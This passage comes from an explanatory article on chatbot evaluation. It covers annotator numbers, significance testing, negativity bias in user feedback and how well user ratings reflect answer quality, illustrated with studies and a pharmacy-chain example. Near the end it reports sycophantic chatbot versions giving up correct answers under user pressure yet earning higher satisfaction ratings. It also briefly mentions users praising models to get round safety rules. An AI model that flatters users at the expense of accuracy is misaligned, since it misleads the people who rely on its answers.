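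A conventional test, which treats the three annotators as the only people whose opinions matter, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the annotators as a sample from a larger population, they found no significant differences. They calculated a reliability coefficient of 0.34, meaning that 34% of the variance in the models' average scores reflects real differences. Their published figures imply that unlimited sentences would raise the coefficient only to about 0.35. They estimated that reaching the conventional standard of 0.8 with the same 290 sentences would take 27 annotators.

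Even 27 annotators may be too few. The models' average scores differed by less than would be expected from the annotators' conflicting preferences alone, so there may be no real difference between the models, in which case no number of annotators could rank them reliably. The estimate also rests on only three people, and emoji summaries are an unusual task.

### When one label per item is enough

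Many test sets check whether a classifier, such as an LLM judge that passes or fails answers, gives the correct label. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that when each item has two possible labels, one of them correct, collecting a single label per item gives a developer with a large enough budget the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two classifiers. They also calculated exact results for more than four billion combinations of settings with smaller budgets, and one label per item was consistently best.

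Wrong labels shrink the measured gap between two classifiers but don't reverse it. If a share *q* of labels is correct, and mistakes are unrelated to which classifier is right, the expected gap is 2*q* − 1 times the true gap. Suppose one classifier is 5 percentage points more accurate than another and annotators are right 80% of the time. With single labels, the expected gap is 3 points. A majority vote of three annotators is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the expected gap to about 4 points, an improvement of 32%. The improvement from a vote of three never exceeds 50%, whatever the annotators' accuracy. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items, with one label each, would make the gap 73% larger relative to random error, because √3 is about 1.73.

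The proof assumes that the developer draws annotators independently for each item, so it doesn't justify having one pharmacist label everything. It also assumes that most annotators would get each item right and that new items cost little apart from the labels. If a professional task takes an expert days to write, it may be worth collecting several labels for it. The result doesn't apply if people reasonably disagree and the developer wants a model to reflect the disagreement.

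### Why the metric matters

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this last case by simulation, since few real datasets have enough labels per item. For each item, the simulator uses patterns in a real dataset to generate the share of people who would choose each label. It then draws *K* human labels and *K* labels for model A from those shares, so A perfectly imitates the human population. It draws model B's labels from shares mixed with noise, so B is worse by design.

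The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings, with total budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and *K* from 1 to 500. They looked for the lowest budget at which a typical difference between A and B was statistically significant, meaning that equally good models would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

They compared several metrics, and two show the contrast most clearly. Accuracy measures whether the model's most common label for an item matches the most common human label. Total variation compares the full label distributions by adding up the differences between the human and model shares for each label.

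Suppose 80% of people would pass an answer. Model A passes it 80% of the time. Model B does the same, but 30% of its labels are replaced with random ones, split evenly between pass and fail, so it passes the answer 71% of the time (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%).

| | One label from each source | A very large number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of model A | 68% | 100% |
| Accuracy of model B | 63% | 100% |
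| Average total variation for model A | 0.64 | 0 |
| Average total variation for model B | 0.75 | 0.18 |

With many labels per item, both models' most common label is "pass", so they have the same accuracy, whereas with one label per item, B's extra "fail" labels still lower its accuracy. Total variation improves with more labels because the random differences between human and model labels average out, leaving only B's real difference from human opinion.

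The simulations mostly followed this pattern. The table gives the results with 30% noise for five sets of labels. Toxicity contains 107,620 social media comments labelled by 17,280 people. For DICES, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety, although *DICES Dataset* (2023) flags 19 of these raters as unreliable. D3code contains comments that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness (*D3CODE*, 2024). The two Jobs sets come from different questions about the same 2,000 tweets. The best *K* is the one that gave the strongest evidence of a difference at the lowest sufficient budget.

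| Dataset | Accuracy: labels needed | Accuracy: best *K* | Total variation: labels needed | Total variation: best *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, five possible labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, twelve possible labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Korn and Welty conclude that developers often need more than ten annotators per item, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough. That advice suits developers who want to compare label distributions, but for accuracy, one or two labels per item were best on four of the five datasets.

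The best *K* also depends on how the developer expresses uncertainty. On DICES, *K* = 80 gave the strongest evidence that A was better by total variation, but *K* = 7 gave the narrowest confidence interval for the size of the difference.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) ran similar simulations for ratings on a scale, using seven datasets. One metric was the average distance between the model's mean rating and the human mean. Another, called Wins, counted how often model A came closer to the human mean than model B. If A's error on an item changes from 0.10 to 0.11 and B's stays at 0.12, the average distance changes but A still wins that item. Making each mean more precise with extra labels should therefore help Wins less than it helps average distance, and the researchers recommend spending more of the budget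 on additional items when using Wins.

Their results support this advice mainly when the models differ a lot. With the largest difference they tested, the best *K* for Wins was never higher than for average distance, and was lower on five of the seven datasets. With a difference half as large, 100 labels per item was best for both metrics on six of the seven. Detecting smaller differences also takes far more labels. On Toxicity, the total number of labels needed for average distance rose from 500 to 2,000 when the researchers halved the difference, and to 10,000 when they halved it again.

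### When annotators label many items

Both sets of simulations treat every label as independent, as if each annotator labelled only one item. In practice, a strict annotator affects every item they label, so 1,000 labels from 20 people contain less information than 1,000 labels from 1,000 people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by resampling real labels in three ways.

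- **Ignoring who gave each label.** The program draws items at random, allowing repeats. For each item, it separately draws *K* labels from the people who labelled it.
- **Keeping a whole panel.** The program draws items and then draws *K* people once. It uses those people's labels on every item, which is possible for DICES because everyone rated every conversation.
- **Keeping batches.** The program draws batches of items that the same people labelled. Within each batch, it draws items and then *K* people, and uses those people for every item in the batch. This suits Toxicity, whose creators gave each group of annotators 20 comments.

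Each method produces a set of human labels. To create model A, the program keeps the same items and draws the annotators again. It creates model B in the same way but changes a fixed share of the labels at random. To measure the difference that chance alone would produce, it also pools the labels of A and B and compares two models drawn from the pool. It repeats the process 1,000 times.

The table shows the lowest budget that gave a significant difference when the program altered 30% of model B's labels, and gives the best *K* in brackets. Distribution error is the average difference between the human and model label shares, similar to total variation.

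| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Distribution error | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, ignoring who gave each label | 500 (1) | 500 (9) | 500 (4) |
| Toxicity, keeping batches | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) | 2,500 (4) |
| DICES, ignoring who gave each label | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| DICES, keeping the whole panel | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) |

On Toxicity, keeping the batches together raised the number of labels needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The researchers tried only certain numbers of labels, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold.

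On DICES, the budgets in the table stayed the same but the evidence became weaker. With 5,000 labels, the *p*-value for accuracy (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) rose from 0.019 to 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05. When the program altered only 20% of model B's labels, 25,000 labels were enough if it ignored who had given them, but even 50,000 were too few if it kept the panel together.

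For the three metrics in the table, the best *K* on DICES was between 40 and 100, whereas accuracy on Toxicity was highest with *K* = 1. This difference may be partly due to the number of annotators available. Each Toxicity comment has labels from only five people, so drawing 40 labels just repeats those five opinions. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues kept only five of the DICES annotators, the results began to resemble those for Toxicity. The Toxicity results are therefore weak evidence that more annotators would not have helped.

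The simulation method matters too. For accuracy on DICES, *Forest vs Tree* recommended one label per conversation and a budget of 1,000, while the resampling study recommended 40 labels and a budget of 5,000. Shared annotators can't explain the difference, because the resampling study got the same answer when it ignored who gave each label. A developer should be wary of copying a best *K* from either study.

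### What simulated differences cannot show

Some of the recommended test sets contain very few items. For total variation on DICES, 500 labels at 80 per conversation cover six conversations. For the Jobs question with twelve possible labels, 250 labels at 240 per tweet cover one tweet. These sets are large enough in the simulation because model B is slightly worse on every item, so almost any item can show the difference.

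Real models often differ on only some questions. Suppose the pharmacy chain's new chatbot is worse only at questions about drug interactions, which make up 2% of all questions. A sample of eight answers has a 15% chance of including at least one about interactions, while a sample of 1,000 would include about 20. If none of the eight answers involved an interaction, having 100 pharmacists label each one wouldn't reveal the problem.

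Some annotators may also like a model's style more than others do, which random noise doesn't simulate. In the emoji study, the preference for longer summaries affected some models more than others, which was a main reason that three annotators weren't enough. The resampling study keeps real annotators' habits but changes model B's labels at random, so it doesn't include this kind of preference. Its budgets may therefore be too low for comparing two chatbots with different styles.

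In all these simulations, model A reproduces human opinion perfectly, whereas a developer usually has to choose between two imperfect models. One model might match the majority more often while the other better reflects how divided people are, and the developer can't settle which matters more by adding annotators. The simulations also give each model *K* labels per item, although many developers run an LLM judge only once. Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their method to chatbots by simulating the ratings that people give to each model's responses, but their experiments don't test this.

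The simulators' recommendations also need testing on new data. Pandita and colleagues could not afford to collect enough labels to check the predictions in *Forest vs Tree*. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) describes a plan to collect new data for this purpose.

### Planning from a pilot

A developer can get a more relevant estimate from a small pilot in which every annotator labels the same answers from both models. The developer can then use the variation in annotators' preferences between the models to calculate how many annotators the full test needs. If those preferences have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting a true difference of 5 points 80% of the time takes at least 32 annotators, however many answers each one labels. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes about a quarter as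 many.

The pilot needs more than a few annotators. With three, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half the estimate to six times the estimate, even if each person labels enough answers to make their preference clear. With ten, the range narrows to about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Ten pharmacists who each grade 30 answers from each version would produce 600 labels, which the developer can also use in the final test set if the guidelines don't change.

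The developer also needs to record who gave each label. A random code that each pharmacist keeps across all items and sessions is enough, and it doesn't reveal the person's name. Without it, 1,000 labels from five people look the same as 1,000 from 1,000 people. In the earlier example with five pharmacists, a developer who treated all the labels as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.016, when the true figure is 0.068.

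Pandita, Welty and colleagues note that public test sets often omit annotator identifiers, so other researchers can't correct the error afterwards. With identifiers, a developer can calculate a confidence interval by resampling annotators as well as answers, and can check whether removing any one annotator changes which model wins.

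## Does user feedback lean towards bad experiences?

The suspicion that people rate a chatbot mainly when it has let them down combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that most feedback is negative, which a developer can check by counting ratings. The second is that dissatisfied users are more likely than satisfied ones to leave feedback, which is called negativity bias. Counting ratings can't show this bias because it leaves out users who gave no feedback.

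### How response rates change the score

Suppose that a share *q* of conversations leave the user satisfied. A share *r*₊ of satisfied users give a thumbs-up, and a share *r*₋ of dissatisfied users give a thumbs-down. Out of *N* conversations, the developer then receives *Nqr*₊ good ratings and *N*(1 − *q*)*r*₋ bad ones. Dividing one by the other removes *N*. If *p* is the positive share of all ratings,

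*p* / (1 − *p*) = [*q* / (1 − *q*)] × (*r*₊ / *r*₋)

The left side is the number of good ratings for every bad one. The right side is the number of satisfied users for every dissatisfied one, multiplied by how likely satisfied users are to respond compared with dissatisfied ones.

When dissatisfied users respond more often than satisfied ones, a chatbot looks worse than it is, as the earlier example of 10,000 conversations showed. But the same ratings can arise in other ways. The table gives three invented cases for the pharmacy chain.

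| Customers who are satisfied | Satisfied customers who respond | Dissatisfied customers who respond | Positive share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 64% |
| 64% | 2% | 2% | 64% |
| 47% | 2% | 1% | 64% |

In the last row, satisfied customers respond more often, so the chatbot looks better than it is. The developer sees the same ratings in all three cases.

The formula does provide a test. Dissatisfied users respond more often exactly when true satisfaction, *q*, is higher than the positive share of ratings, *p*. A developer who sees 64% positive ratings and blames negativity bias is therefore assuming that more than 64% of users are satisfied. Sometimes there is good evidence for that kind of assumption, and sometimes there is none. (The formula also assumes that people's ratings match how satisfied they are.)

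### What people leave in each channel

Many chatbots have a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 563,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed older data from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. The data cover its first three and a half months and include 2.8 million chatbot messages.

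Some products ask users for a rating instead of waiting for one. Sounding Board, a University of Washington chatbot that won Amazon's Alexa Prize in 2017, talked to people through their Alexa devices. At the end of each conversation, Amazon's system asked users to rate how they felt about speaking with the chatbot again, on a scale of 1 to 5. *Sounding Board* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) reports the results for 160,210 conversations.

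Researchers have also looked for feedback in what users type after a model answers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of messages from 372 Google developers to Cider Chat, the company's internal coding assistant. A language model classified the tone of each message that followed an answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read 223 conversations and marked every place where the user praised the model, corrected it, repeated a request or asked for something that was missing.

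Finally, people review AI apps in public. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) analysed 17,012 app-store reviews of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity.

| Channel | How much of the use received feedback | Positive share of feedback | Negative share of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, buttons, 2024–25 | Not reported | 80% | 20% |
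| BlenderBot 3, buttons, 2022 | 4.5% of messages | 51% | 49% |
| Cider Chat, buttons, 2025 | 0.6% of messages | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sounding Board, requested ratings, 2017 | 43% of conversations | 40% gave 5 | 23% gave 1 or 2 |
| Cider Chat, tone of the next message, 2025 | 8% of messages | About 1 in 8 | About 7 in 8 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, feedback in the conversation | 35% of conversations | 9% | 91% |
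| App stores, reviews of ten words or more, 2025–26 | Unknown | 51% gave five stars | 26% gave one star |

These figures show that feedback is not always mostly negative. Buttons, requested ratings and reviews produced more positive feedback than negative, though only slightly more for BlenderBot 3. Users' next messages contained far more complaints than praise.

Response rates also depend on what the developer counts. Users rated only 4.5% of BlenderBot 3's messages, but 19% of conversations contained a rating and 31% of users left at least one. On Cider Chat, users rated 0.6% of messages, and 2% of conversations contained a rating. A developer who compares response rates between products should check that the rates use the same unit.

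### Buttons and requested ratings

Claude's ratings averaged almost four thumbs-up for every thumbs-down. If satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to leave a rating, 80% of the interactions were satisfactory. If dissatisfied users were five times as likely to leave one, the true figure was 95%, and if satisfied users were twice as likely, it was 66%. The published data don't show whether, or by how much, the response rates differed. The researchers drew about 42,857 ratings from each full month, however many ratings users had left, so the sample size doesn't show how often people used the buttons.

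The positive share also changed over time, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 72.8% that December and 83.7% by October 2025. Between the two Octobers, the number of good ratings for each bad one rose by about 65%, from 3.1 to 5.1. Claude may have satisfied more people, but the ratio would also have risen this much with no change in satisfaction if dissatisfied users' response rate had fallen by about 40% relative to that of satisfied users.

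The share of rated interactions about software development also fell, while the share about personal subjects such as relationships and health grew. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, people may have fewer basic failures to report. They also warn that users may be more likely to rate answers that were notably helpful or notably bad, but they don't measure this.

BlenderBot 3 offers better evidence, because people other than the users judged some of the messages. Users liked 2.26% of all its messages and disliked 2.20%. In ordinary conversations, they liked 2.58% and disliked 2.43%. In conversations where a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages, they liked 1.48% and disliked 1.63%.

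Xu and colleagues had crowd workers judge samples of messages as good or bad, including messages that users had not rated. Scaling those judgements up to the full set gives a rough estimate that users rated about 3.3% of the messages crowd workers considered good and 6.8% of those they considered bad. Bad messages were therefore about twice as likely to receive any rating.

In the same data, about half of the users' ratings were positive, while the crowd workers considered about 82% of all messages good. If users were also satisfied with 82% of messages, then by the test above, dissatisfied users were between four and five times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. This estimate is higher than the factor of two because users also disliked many messages that the crowd workers considered good.

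Users may have been harder to please than crowd workers, who had not asked the questions. But the two response rates would be equal only if users were dissatisfied with about half of all messages, nearly three times the crowd workers' 18%. Negativity bias therefore seems likely in user feedback on BlenderBot 3, although the size of the bias is uncertain and the chatbot is far less capable than current ones.

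Asking for a rating can reach many more people, but it doesn't remove the problem. Users gave the chatbot Sounding Board an average of 3.65 out of 5, but 57% of conversations ended without a rating. Longer conversations tended to get higher ratings. If people who gave up early also skipped the rating, the average would be too high. A panel of independent judges gave Sounding Board a lower average, 3.17, which fits that explanation, but they were scoring a competition and may have been stricter than people chatting at home.

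### Follow-up messages

Negativity bias is much easier to establish in follow-up messages. On Cider Chat, about 7% of all user messages had a negative tone and 1% had a positive one. If satisfied and dissatisfied developers had been equally likely to express their feelings, about seven of every eight answers would have been unsatisfactory. That is hard to believe, because these developers kept using the tool, sending an average of 97 messages each in nine weeks.

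The exact ratio is less certain. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, the automatic labels matched theirs for 85% of negative messages, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones. Messages labelled neutral were about nine times as common as the rest combined, so mistakes in that group could change the ratio considerably. The classifier had also mistaken pasted error messages for anger, which the researchers corrected by separating the developer's own words from the computer's output.

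In the LMSYS conversations, the ratio of complaints to praise depends on what counts as a complaint. Of the 101 examples of feedback, 9 were praise. In 37, the user repeated or rephrased a request, and in 24 the user asked for clarification. In the other 31, the user told the model it was wrong, with or without explaining how. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count everything except praise as negative, but they acknowledge that a request for clarification often means the answer was on the right track.

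| What counts as negative | Negative examples | Positive examples | Negative examples for each positive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except praise | 92 | 9 | 10.2 |
| Everything except praise and requests for clarification | 68 | 9 | 7.6 |
| Only messages that tell the model it was wrong | 31 | 9 | 3.4 |

Negative feedback outnumbers praise even under the strictest definition, though the margin is a third of what it is under the broadest. The researchers also used a language model to search more than 334,000 conversations and found about 15 negative examples for each positive one. That figure rests on many more conversations but less reliable labels. In a test, only 43% of the passages the model picked out matched feedback that the human reader had marked.

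Feedback counts can also lean negative because unhappy users send more messages. On Cider Chat, conversations with a negative tone lasted about 10 turns on average, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. If every failure led to three corrections and every success to one "thanks", a chatbot that succeeded half the time would appear to receive 75% negative feedback, even with every user responding. Counting each conversation once would remove this distortion.

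User feedback leans most clearly towards bad experiences late in a conversation. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations from LMSYS and WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats. In the LMSYS conversations, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onwards. For WildChat, the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86. Later messages often contained negative feedback and rarely contained praise. This may be partly because people whose first answer was good enough had already left.

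A third of the Cider Chat conversations consisted of a single question, so they had no later message to classify and were left out of the count. Some of the developers who asked those questions probably got what they needed, while others may have given up.

Even in this channel, many bad answers get no complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their results with an earlier sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019. Annotators had found 48 chatbot errors but only 11 messages in which a user reacted to one. If each message concerned a different error, users reacted to less than a quarter of the errors. The newer conversations contained more than twice as much negative feedback, which the researchers attributed to higher expectations and more natural conversation. They had no similar count of good answers that received no thanks.

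### Public reviews

App-store reviews lean positive, but a developer can accidentally make them look more negative by filtering out short ones. Hossain, Jahan and Shammo began with 52,080 reviews in English and removed those with fewer than ten words, because their software needed more text to identify a topic. This discarded 66% of the reviews. Brief praise made up a disproportionate share of those discarded, and the researchers warn that the remaining reviews are more critical as a result.

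If, for example, 70% of the discarded short reviews gave five stars, including them would raise the five-star share from 51% to about 64%. Even among the reviews the researchers kept, longer ones were more negative after they controlled for the app and the topic. A developer who reads only detailed comments will therefore see more criticism than one who looks at all the ratings.

Reviews also cover much more than a chatbot's answers. The topics with the highest share of negative reviews were advertising (91%), signing in and managing accounts (89%), server problems (83%) and subscription prices (73%). Claude had the lowest average rating of the six apps, 3.19 stars, and its reviewers often complained about having to verify a phone number. People who can't sign in can still write a review but have no answers to rate, which may help to explain why the reviews gave a worse impression of Claude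 than its thumbs ratings did. The people and the rating methods also differed.

Other services that ask for ratings also receive mostly positive ones. In *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018), 68.1% of customers' ratings of live chat sessions were 4 or 5 stars. The paper starts from the suspicion that customers who rate a session are likely to be happier than those who don't, which is the opposite of the suspicion about chatbots. A high average alone can't show which suspicion is right, because good service and a positivity bias would both produce it.

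### Why dissatisfied users might respond more

Psychologists use "negativity bias" for the broader tendency of bad events to affect people more strongly than comparable good ones. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister et al., 2001) and *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (Rozin and Royzman, 2001) review evidence that this is generally the case. If strong feelings prompt people to rate, dissatisfied users should respond more often. But the link between strong feelings and rating needs its own evidence, because an angry customer may close the window instead of pressing thumbs-down.

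Users have a more practical motive for making corrections. A customer who asked about blood pressure tablets and got an answer about antidepressants can type "No, my blood pressure tablets" and get a better answer, but would gain nothing useful by typing "thank you". Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain the shortage of praise this way, and Nam and colleagues suggest a similar motive for requests to clarify or refine an answer.

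This explanation fits the difference between channels. A thumbs-down usually does nothing for the person who gives it, and buttons produced much less negative feedback than follow-up messages did. On BlenderBot 3, a thumbs-down also took more effort, because it opened a menu for giving the reason. Liu and colleagues found many attempts to get round the model's safety rules in the LMSYS conversations where users praised it. This also fits the explanation, because those users were using praise to encourage the model to go further.

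A better test would compare button ratings and messages from the same users of one product. Cider Chat had both, and the developers who used it left about 200 button ratings, but Nam and colleagues don't report how many were positive. If most of the ratings were positive and most of the same developers' messages were negative, that would be good evidence that usefulness matters more than a general tendency to dwell on bad experiences.

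### When extreme experiences prompt ratings

People may be more likely to leave feedback about unusual experiences, good or bad. Hossain and colleagues offer this explanation for app-store ratings, where only about 24% of reviewers chose two, three or four stars. A preference for rating extreme experiences increases the number of both delighted and furious reviews, though the furious ones can make it look like negativity bias. In the invented example below, users with one-star or five-star experiences are four times as likely to respond as everyone else.

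| Experience | Share of users | Response rate | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 20% | 4% | 46% |
| Four stars | 50% | 1% | 29% |
| Three stars | 20% | 1% | 11% |
| Two stars | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| One star | 5% | 4% | 11% |

The share of one-star ratings is more than twice the share of users who had a one-star experience. Yet the average rating is 3.94, higher than the 3.75 it would be if everyone responded, because more users were delighted than furious. If those proportions were reversed, the same response rates would make the average too low.

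Many ratings at both ends of the scale don't prove that the habit exists, either, because experiences of an app can themselves be extreme. Claude may have worked very well for some reviewers, while others could not get past the sign-in page.

### Why satisfied users might respond more

Dissatisfied users can also leave before they give any feedback. On Cider Chat, developers whose messages were more negative over four weeks were slightly less likely to use the tool in the next four, with a correlation of 0.15 between average tone and returning. The link is weak and may have other causes. But people who stop using a chatbot also stop rating it, so if dissatisfied users leave more often, the ratings come increasingly from people who like it. The study also left out developers who made ten requests or fewer, some of whom may have tried the tool once and disliked it.

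Online shops have a similar problem, because most people who review a product chose to buy it and expected to like it. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* lists this among the reasons that ratings may be too high. Another is social influence, in which people who see good ratings give good ratings themselves. This could affect app-store reviews, which anyone can read before writing their own. It is less likely to affect thumbs-up ratings, since users generally don't see how others rated the same answer.

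### When the subject makes the difference

An overall negativity bias can appear in feedback even if users' satisfaction does not affect whether they leave a rating. Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot answers 25,000 questions about medicines and 25,000 about opening hours. Customers are satisfied with 60% of the medicine answers and 96% of the opening-hours answers. They rate 2% of the medicine answers and 0.2% of the others, whether or not they are satisfied.

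| Subject | Satisfied customers | Dissatisfied customers | Good ratings | Bad ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 15,000 | 10,000 | 300 | 200 |
| Opening hours | 24,000 | 1,000 | 48 | 2 |
| Total | 39,000 | 11,000 | 348 | 202 |

Overall, 78% of customers are satisfied, but only 63% of the ratings are positive, because dissatisfied customers respond 1.8% of the time and satisfied ones 0.9%. Within each subject, however, the two groups respond at the same rate. The overall difference arises because customers care more about medicines, so they respond more often on that subject, which is also harder for the chatbot to get right.

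Differences of this size between subjects are plausible. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites reports from working chatbots in which some groups of questions received feedback 10 to 30 times as often as others. A developer who finds an overall bias should therefore compare response rates within each subject before concluding that unhappy people are more likely to give feedback.

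### Measuring the response rates

Much of the discussion of negativity bias rests on assumed response rates. For example, *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* simulates dissatisfied users who are 1 to 10 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, typically about 3 times. The BlenderBot 3 estimates are similar in size. But the simulation excludes cases where satisfied users respond more often, and Claude's ratings would be compatible with such a case.

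A developer can measure the ratio by surveying users overall. Suppose the pharmacy chain picks 400 conversations at random and asks those customers whether the answer helped, and they all reply. It doesn't matter whether any of them pressed a button. If 90% say yes while 64% of thousands of ordinary button ratings are positive, the formula gives a ratio of five to one. Allowing for chance in the survey, dissatisfied customers are between about 3.7 and 7.3 times as likely to use the buttons as satisfied ones.

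The assumption that everyone replies to the survey is weak. Sounding Board asked for ratings out loud and got them in 43% of conversations, and a message on a screen is easier to ignore. If dissatisfied customers are also more likely to answer the survey, it will understate satisfaction, and the chain will underestimate the bias in its button feedback.

The chain could also show a rating request in a random half of conversations and only the buttons in the other half. If the request raised both the response rate and the positive share, the extra ratings would have come mostly from satisfied customers who normally stay silent. That would be evidence of negativity bias in the ordinary ratings, unless the request itself made people more generous. Comparing Sounding Board with BlenderBot 3 can't replace this experiment, because the two chatbots differed in their users, rating scales and answer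 quality.

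## What does a user's rating say about the answer?

Even if every user left a rating, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down would not always show whether the answer was good. Users rate how well an answer suits them, based on what they know at the time. A golden dataset usually needs a label for something narrower, such as whether the answer is correct and safe. The table shows how user ratings and these labels can match or differ at the pharmacy chain.

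| What happened | Example | Likely rating | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer was wrong and the customer noticed | The chatbot gives a dose that contradicts the packet | Thumbs-down | Fail |
| The answer was correct but unwelcome | It tells a customer with kidney disease to avoid ibuprofen | Thumbs-down | Pass |
| The chatbot was right to refuse | It won't supply prescription tablets without a prescription | Thumbs-down | Pass |
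| The chatbot didn't guess an unstated wish | It suggests a gelatine capsule to a customer who hasn't said they are vegetarian | Thumbs-down | Pass, for the question as asked |
| The answer was wrong and the customer didn't notice | It leaves out the kidney warning | Thumbs-up | Fail |

The rating matches the label only in the first case.

A thumbs-down becomes weaker evidence of an error as a chatbot improves. In an invented example, all customers rate their answers, and they give a thumbs-down to half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. As the chatbot makes fewer errors, a larger share of the thumbs-downs goes to right answers.

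| Wrong answers out of 10,000 | Wrong answers that customers dislike | Right answers that customers dislike | Share of thumbs-downs given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 71% |
| 500 | 250 | 475 | 34% |

The customers in the second row are just as good at spotting errors, but the chatbot makes fewer of them. A developer who labelled every thumbs-down a "fail" would be right most of the time with the old chatbot and wrong most of the time with the new one.

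### An early check on BlenderBot 3

When Meta launched BlenderBot 3 in 2022, its researchers took a sample of the messages that users had rated and showed each one to three crowd workers. The crowd workers agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of their dislikes.

The second figure is high partly because the researchers counted a message as disliked if any one of the three crowd workers disliked it. If each crowd worker had the same independent chance of disliking a message, a 41% chance would be enough for at least one of the three to dislike it 79% of the time. For the messages that users liked, the same calculation gives 11%. Real messages vary in quality, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher. Users' ratings were clearly informative, but a single crowd worker may have seen nothing wrong with about half of the messages that users disliked.

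Users and crowd workers also gave different reasons. Users said that about 47% of the messages they disliked were off topic and 40% were nonsensical or incorrect. Crowd workers put the figures at 73% and 27%. Some users were also trying to provoke the chatbot, so their ratings may have been insincere too. These percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

### Errors that users don't report

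Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for failures that users had not mentioned. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong.

Users didn't necessarily miss 79% of failures, because most of the conversations consisted of a single question and answer, with no later message in which the user could complain. Among longer conversations, the share fell to 50%. The most common kind of invisible failure was an abrupt end to the conversation, and some of those users may have left because they had noticed the problem. The missing kidney warning is closer to what Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, in which the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence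 and the user accepts it.

The labels also come from language models. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed in 94% of cases on whether a conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible, but both worked from the same summary of warning signs. When they read the conversations directly, they agreed in 86%. Newer models failed on fewer than 10% of a sample of the same questions, compared with about 42% for the original answers. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have complained.

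Users who are more skilled at using AI report failures more readily. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least skilled users and 22.1% among the most skilled, who were more inclined to push back and refine an answer. The skilled users also had more failures overall. A developer who counted complaints could therefore conclude that the chatbot served its most skilled users worst, when they may have attempted more and spoken up more often.

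People can miss errors even when asked to assess an answer. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants read chatbots' advice on problems such as a partner using technology to monitor or harass someone, then rated how confident they would feel following it and how difficult it would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those that experts considered flawed. The participants also agreed poorly with each other, which would make a real difference harder to detect.

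### Correct answers that users dislike

Users may prefer an answer that agrees with them, which rewards sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy). In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created several versions of one chatbot by varying GPT-5.4-mini's instructions. The "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement, two sycophantic versions put agreement first to different degrees, and an ordinary version had no special instructions.

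All the versions did about equally well on neutral questions. In another test, where a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%. Yet when 200 people each discussed three political topics with one of the versions, they gave the objective version the lowest ratings. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version.

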